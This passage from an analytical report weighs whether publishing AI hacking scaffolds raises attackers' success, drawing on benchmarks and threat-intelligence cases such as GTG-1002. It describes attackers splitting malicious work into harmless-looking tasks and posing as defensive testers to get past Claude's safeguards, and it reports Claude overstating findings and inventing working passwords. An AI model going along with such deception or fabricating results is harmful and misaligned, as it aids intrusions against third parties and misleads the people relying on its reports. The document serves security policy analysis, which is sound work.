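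For an attacker with model m, publishing scaffold s changes the success rate by:

R(m, s) = P(m, s) − P(m, s′)

P is the share of targets the attacker breaks into, and s′ is the best alternative already available to this attacker, such as an older public framework, a commercial coding agent or something the attacker could build. A release can also save time and money, so a full account includes the labour of building or adapting s′ and any difference in running costs.

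R depends on the attacker as well as the model. A spy agency with its own programmers may already have something better than s, while a beginner may have only a chatbot. R also tends to fall over time as alternatives improve, even if nobody changes the published scaffold.

Suppose a criminal has GPT-5.2 and a list of 100 websites as weak as the XBOW applications, and someone publishes PentestGPT v2. The scores that Deng and colleagues and Dhakal and colleagues measured with this model give two very different answers:

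| Best alternative | Sites breached with it | Sites breached with PentestGPT v2 | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent, the best of the older hacking scaffolds | 61 | 83 | +22 |
| Codex, an ordinary coding agent | 80 | 83 | +3 |

Releasing PentestGPT v2 lets a criminal break into 22 more sites if the best alternative is PentestAgent, but only three more if the criminal can install Codex, and a difference that small could be luck. The savings are also smaller when Codex is the alternative. PentestGPT v2 costs roughly $0.32 per site and Codex $0.49, so the criminal saves about $17 on the whole list. The release would save weeks of work for someone who would otherwise have written a scaffold, but with Codex available there is little reason to write one.

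In the April tests by Peng and colleagues, the public framework CyberStrikeAI even did worse than both ordinary coding agents on the same model. An attacker who knew this would ignore CyberStrikeAI, so its release would make no difference to them. But criminals did choose it. An attacker who chose it because its developer advertised it for hacking would probably do worse on such tasks than with a coding agent.

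### Cochise and the price of a scaffold

A working scaffold can be very short. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, present a 630-line version of the agent that Deng and colleagues had tested on GOAD. It combines a task tree like PentestGPT's with short-lived executors like D-CIPHER's, which run their commands from a Linux machine inside the target network. Happe and Cito compared the amount of code in four systems:

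| System | Core lines of code | Lines in the whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| Cochise | 630 | 1,328 |
| PentestGPT | 1,822, not counting Claude Code | 3,779 |
| Incalmo | 4,902 | 52,603 |
| CAI | 9,100 | 41,183 |

They then ran Cochise on GOAD five times with each of two models. Every run compromised at least one of the network's three domains, and three of the five runs with each model compromised all three.

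| Model | Accounts compromised per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

Opus worked faster, but each account cost nearly seven times as much. Three successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, so the equal scores don't show that the models are equally good.

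Cochise also starts with control of a machine inside the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Happe and Cito compare GOAD to a small company's badly maintained network and say it now leaves little room to measure further progress. That makes it a poor test of whether elaborate planners still help the newest models.

Those 630 lines may still help. In pilot runs on GOAD, mini-SWE-agent, a simple command-line scaffold, managed the first steps of an attack but not a multi-stage compromise. Happe and Cito caution that they tested one scaffold with one model at one time. They also didn't test the alternative most attackers would choose, a full coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which has more support for long tasks than mini-SWE-agent. The pilot therefore suggests that Cochise beats a very bare agent, but R could still be close to zero.

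### What a line count leaves out

A competent programmer could write 630 lines in a few days. Happe and Cito call the line count a "coarse proxy" for complexity, and it is even less accurate as a measure of cost.

Some of what the count omits is other people's software. PentestGPT depends on Claude Code, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, and looks small only because the count excludes them. Cochise depends on a library for calling different models and on the security tools that come with Kali Linux. An attacker doesn't have to build any of this software, but does have to know which tools to choose and how to fix them when they break.

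Developers also need a target to attack so they can test whether a change helped, and GOAD takes at least 32 GB of memory and about 190 GB of disk space. Happe and Cito published their first paper on hacking with language models in 2023, so three years of work preceded the 630 lines. Even the most valuable additions can be very short and still take work to find. depthfirst only added an explanation of the CyberGym test program to a prompt, but someone first had to work out what the agent had misunderstood.

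Scaffolds also need upkeep, because a rule that suits one model may severely hamper the next, as XBow-Competition's stopping rule did with GPT-5.2. Someone who downloads a scaffold but can't repair it may get worse results after switching to a better model.

AI can do some of this work, though. In the Princeton experiment by Wei and colleagues, a useful redesign of an agent's workflow cost less than $36 in computing time. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, whose collection of scripts would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers. Most of the code looked AI-written. It failed in unusual cases, and the attacker lacked the expertise to debug failed attacks.

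Attackers may not pay for the model either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid model. When attackers use stolen keys, the model costs given in benchmark studies fall on the keys' owners.

### RAND's chatbot trial and its sequel

Beginners used to rely on a chatbot instead of an agent scaffold, and typed in the commands themselves. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, measured how much that helped. The UK's AISI commissioned the study from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack chains, half of them with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half without.

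The effect of AI on completing an attack was generally too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, so the chatbots seem to have helped people start an attack more than finish it. Refusals were also an obstacle. Half of the participants with AI met at least one, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

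RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in mainly when a process hung.

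This is a striking change in less than a year, but it isn't a measurement of what Claude Code added. The model changed at the same time:

| | Person using a chatbot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody finished the harder challenges in eight hours | Not tested |
| 2026 models | Not tested | Solved every challenge in under an hour |

The 2025 models were not tested in Claude Code, and novices were not tested with a 2026 chatbot. Success on the harder challenges would have pointed mostly to the scaffold in the first case and mostly to the model in the second. The people using the models also changed, from recruited participants to the researchers running the test. Not every run started from scratch, either. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money.

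The sequel still helps answer the question of release, even without the missing cells. An attacker in 2026 has both the newer model and Claude Code. That combination already succeeds every time on these challenges, so no published hacking scaffold could raise the success rate. It could save at most a few hours and part of the $20. Nobody was trying to detect and stop the attacks on RAND's targets, and a specialised scaffold might add more where somebody is defending the target.

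### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

The operators had written a framework that ran several instances of Claude Code together. It split an attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave each to a separate instance. The framework also tracked the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the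 AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

The group built this framework overwhelmingly from open-source penetration-testing tools, and its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. Anthropic gives no figure for the cost of that work. It calls the operation well resourced, so the group's spending may be a poor guide to what a lone criminal would have to spend.

The framework also hid the purpose of the work, a function that CTF benchmarks don't measure. Each small task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests. An ordinary coding agent may score nearly as well as a specialised scaffold on a practice website and still refuse to attack a real ministry. For attackers who depend on a commercial model with safeguards, the best alternative to a specialised scaffold may therefore be worse than its benchmark score suggests.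 The deception needed little engineering, though, and it eventually failed because the sustained activity triggered detection.

Even with better orchestration, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Irregular took the case as a sign that models could be tactically useful with the right scaffold and human help. In late 2025, it thought the main obstacles to automating more of an intrusion lay in how people connected models to tools and workflows.

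In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, yet it had used only 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The researchers conclude that its scaffold set it apart and expect scaffolds to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future.

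That finding rests mostly on one group. The risk score also counts who the attacker is and how much harm they did or could do, so a state-backed group that breaks into governments would score highly with almost any scaffold. In the same data, 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and whether an attacker used a chatbot, the API or a coding tool did not predict risk. If scaffolds do separate attackers, the difference must come from what they build on top of a general agent, since most of them already have one.

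### Criminals and public frameworks

GTG-1002 used an attack framework it had written itself in 2025, but within a year other attackers were using public ones. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which ran on public frameworks or software derived from them. According to the report, such frameworks, including PentAGI, reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had built.

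One of the users was GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who used an open-source penetration-testing platform against companies' web applications and let its agents look for and exploit flaws unsupervised. Another was GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and breached at least 14 of them.

Attackers can adopt such tools very quickly. HexStrike AI, released in 2025, connects models to more than 150 security tools, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers were already trying to use it on newly disclosed flaws. Security Affairs' *Crooks turn HexStrike AI into a weapon for fresh vulnerabilities* quotes the security company Check Point, which saw criminals discussing this within hours of the tool's release. The criminals boasted on an underground forum that HexStrike cut the time to exploit a flaw from days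 to under ten minutes, but that figure is not a measurement.

CyberStrikeAI has the best-documented history. Its developer published the first code in November 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, but one belonged to the criminal in AWS's investigation, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* covered the security company TrendAI's analysis of another campaign that used the framework.

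By November such tools had spread widely. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google had seen state-backed and criminal groups adopt multi-agent frameworks to speed up multi-stage intrusions. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) describes free tools that help attackers breach corporate networks within hours.

### Did the releases make the difference?

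All of this is good evidence that attackers use public scaffolds, but much weaker evidence that the scaffolds increased the damage. The two most detailed cases suggest that the scaffold wasn't decisive.

The FortiGate criminal got in through management pages that were exposed to the internet and protected by weak passwords. AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The criminal then used well-known hacking tools and scripts written by AI. CyberInsider summarises an independent researcher's study of files from an exposed server that seems to belong to the same campaign. The files include a custom component that sent information about each victim to DeepSeek and Claude and got back attack plans, and another that processed stolen firewall settings in bulk. So this attacker seems to have had a home-made alternative to CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI at the criminal's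 address on 30 January, and AWS saw the address in use until 18 February. The criminal may have moved the framework to another machine or continued the campaign without it.

This criminal may also have read published research. Some of the attack plans, which a model wrote, referred to academic work on offensive AI agents. AWS infers that the criminal follows the literature, but the model could have supplied the references from its training. Whether or not the criminal read the research, most attempts to go beyond the simplest automated attacks failed, and the criminal moved on from hard targets to easier ones.

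The hacktivist's campaign characteristically exploited a WordPress flaw that nobody had documented. The hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug the exploit, which worked on at least four sites. A public framework may have helped manage the agents and cover more targets, but the flaw and the exploit came from the hacktivist and the model.

Attackers also have alternatives to building their own scaffold. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who ran DeepSeek in the Hermes Agent framework and added two custom hacking skills. The framework already had a command line, remote control through Telegram and a system for adding skills. Check Point Research (2026) found criminals selling access to attack platforms with the model, the jailbreak and the rest of the AI pipeline built in. If one public framework disappeared, its users could turn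 to any of these alternatives.

To show that a framework's release mattered, investigators would need to know what its users could do beforehand. It would be fairly convincing if an attacker had failed with a coding agent and then succeeded with the framework, using the same model on similar targets. Threat-intelligence reports seldom contain such a comparison, because their writers see an operation only after it has begun. The reports also cover a selected set of attacks. Anthropic, for example, can observe only attackers who use Claude, and it chose its most notable cases for publication.

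### The case for publishing

Happe and Cito released Cochise's source code and logs from attacks on GOAD, mainly for other researchers, who need a common baseline and can study the logs without running the network themselves. They acknowledge that the work could help attackers and say they are concerned by how much ordinary models have improved since their earlier study.

In their defence, Happe and Cito argue that Cochise is so small that its hacking ability must come from the model, so the companies that sell the models can limit misuse by controlling who gets access to the most dangerous abilities. They add that attackers usually pick up ready-made tools instead of building their own, so a readable research prototype should mostly benefit researchers and defenders.

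The first part of this fits the results from ordinary coding agents. It also fits the behavior of GTG-50020, a criminal who already had a public attack platform and still tried more than a dozen ways to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not released. All the attempts failed. The effort suggests that GTG-50020 valued a better model more than a better scaffold, though resale may have been part of the motive.

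The point about ready-made tools is less reassuring, because a published agent can itself be a ready-made tool. The defence works for Cochise, which has no exploit library or dashboard and requires its user to set up an attack machine, but it wouldn't work for CyberStrikeAI, which offers over 100 integrated tools and predefined attack roles.

### The case against

People who worry about public releases argue first that they save attackers effort. A criminal who downloads PentAGI skips the programming, the testing and much of the learning. Coding agents have made scaffolds easier to build, but downloading one still saves work for someone who wants many agents working on many targets, because Claude Code doesn't set that up by itself.

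A small effect can also matter at scale. An R of 3 percentage points means three more victims on a list of 100 websites and 300 more on a list of 10,000. Anthropic argues that automation lowers the cost of each attack while the possible reward stays the same, so targets that weren't worth the trouble become worth attacking. A success rate measured on a fixed set of targets doesn't include these additional attacks.

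The most serious objection concerns models that attackers run on their own machines. No company can refuse these attackers' requests or ban their accounts, so Happe and Cito's safeguard does not apply. Happe and Cito also list helping smaller models among the lasting benefits of a scaffold. An attacker with a weak local model may have no good alternative to a scaffold, since these models often fail in ordinary agents. R could be large for that attacker even if it is close to zero for someone with GPT-5.5 and Codex.

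Scaffolds help weak models mostly through code that does the hacking for them, such as Incalmo's ready-made actions. In tests by Yu and colleagues, verified attack templates helped even a strong model. Releasing a library of tested exploits is therefore riskier than releasing 630 lines of code that pass tasks from a planner to an executor.

### Withholding and withdrawing

A developer can also withhold the dangerous part of a scaffold. This denies attackers a shortcut and gives defenders time to fix the flaws it would exploit, but other researchers can't check the results or use the agent as a baseline. Publishing only the logs would be a compromise. Others could examine what the agent did without getting a program to run, though a detailed log also records the attack.

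Anthropic held back its most capable model from general release while its researchers studied the model's hacking abilities through Project Glasswing, so that they could design safeguards before criminals had access to it. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. That may be because access was limited, because the safeguards worked, or because the company failed to detect misuse. Claude Code, meanwhile, was available to anyone with an account, and most of the banned hackers had used it.

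A scaffold is hard to withdraw once it has been published. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook discontinued the public version in November because attackers had abused it. Independent copies of the code remained online, so anyone who wanted the framework could still download it, though attackers who relied on ThreatBook's updates may eventually fall behind.
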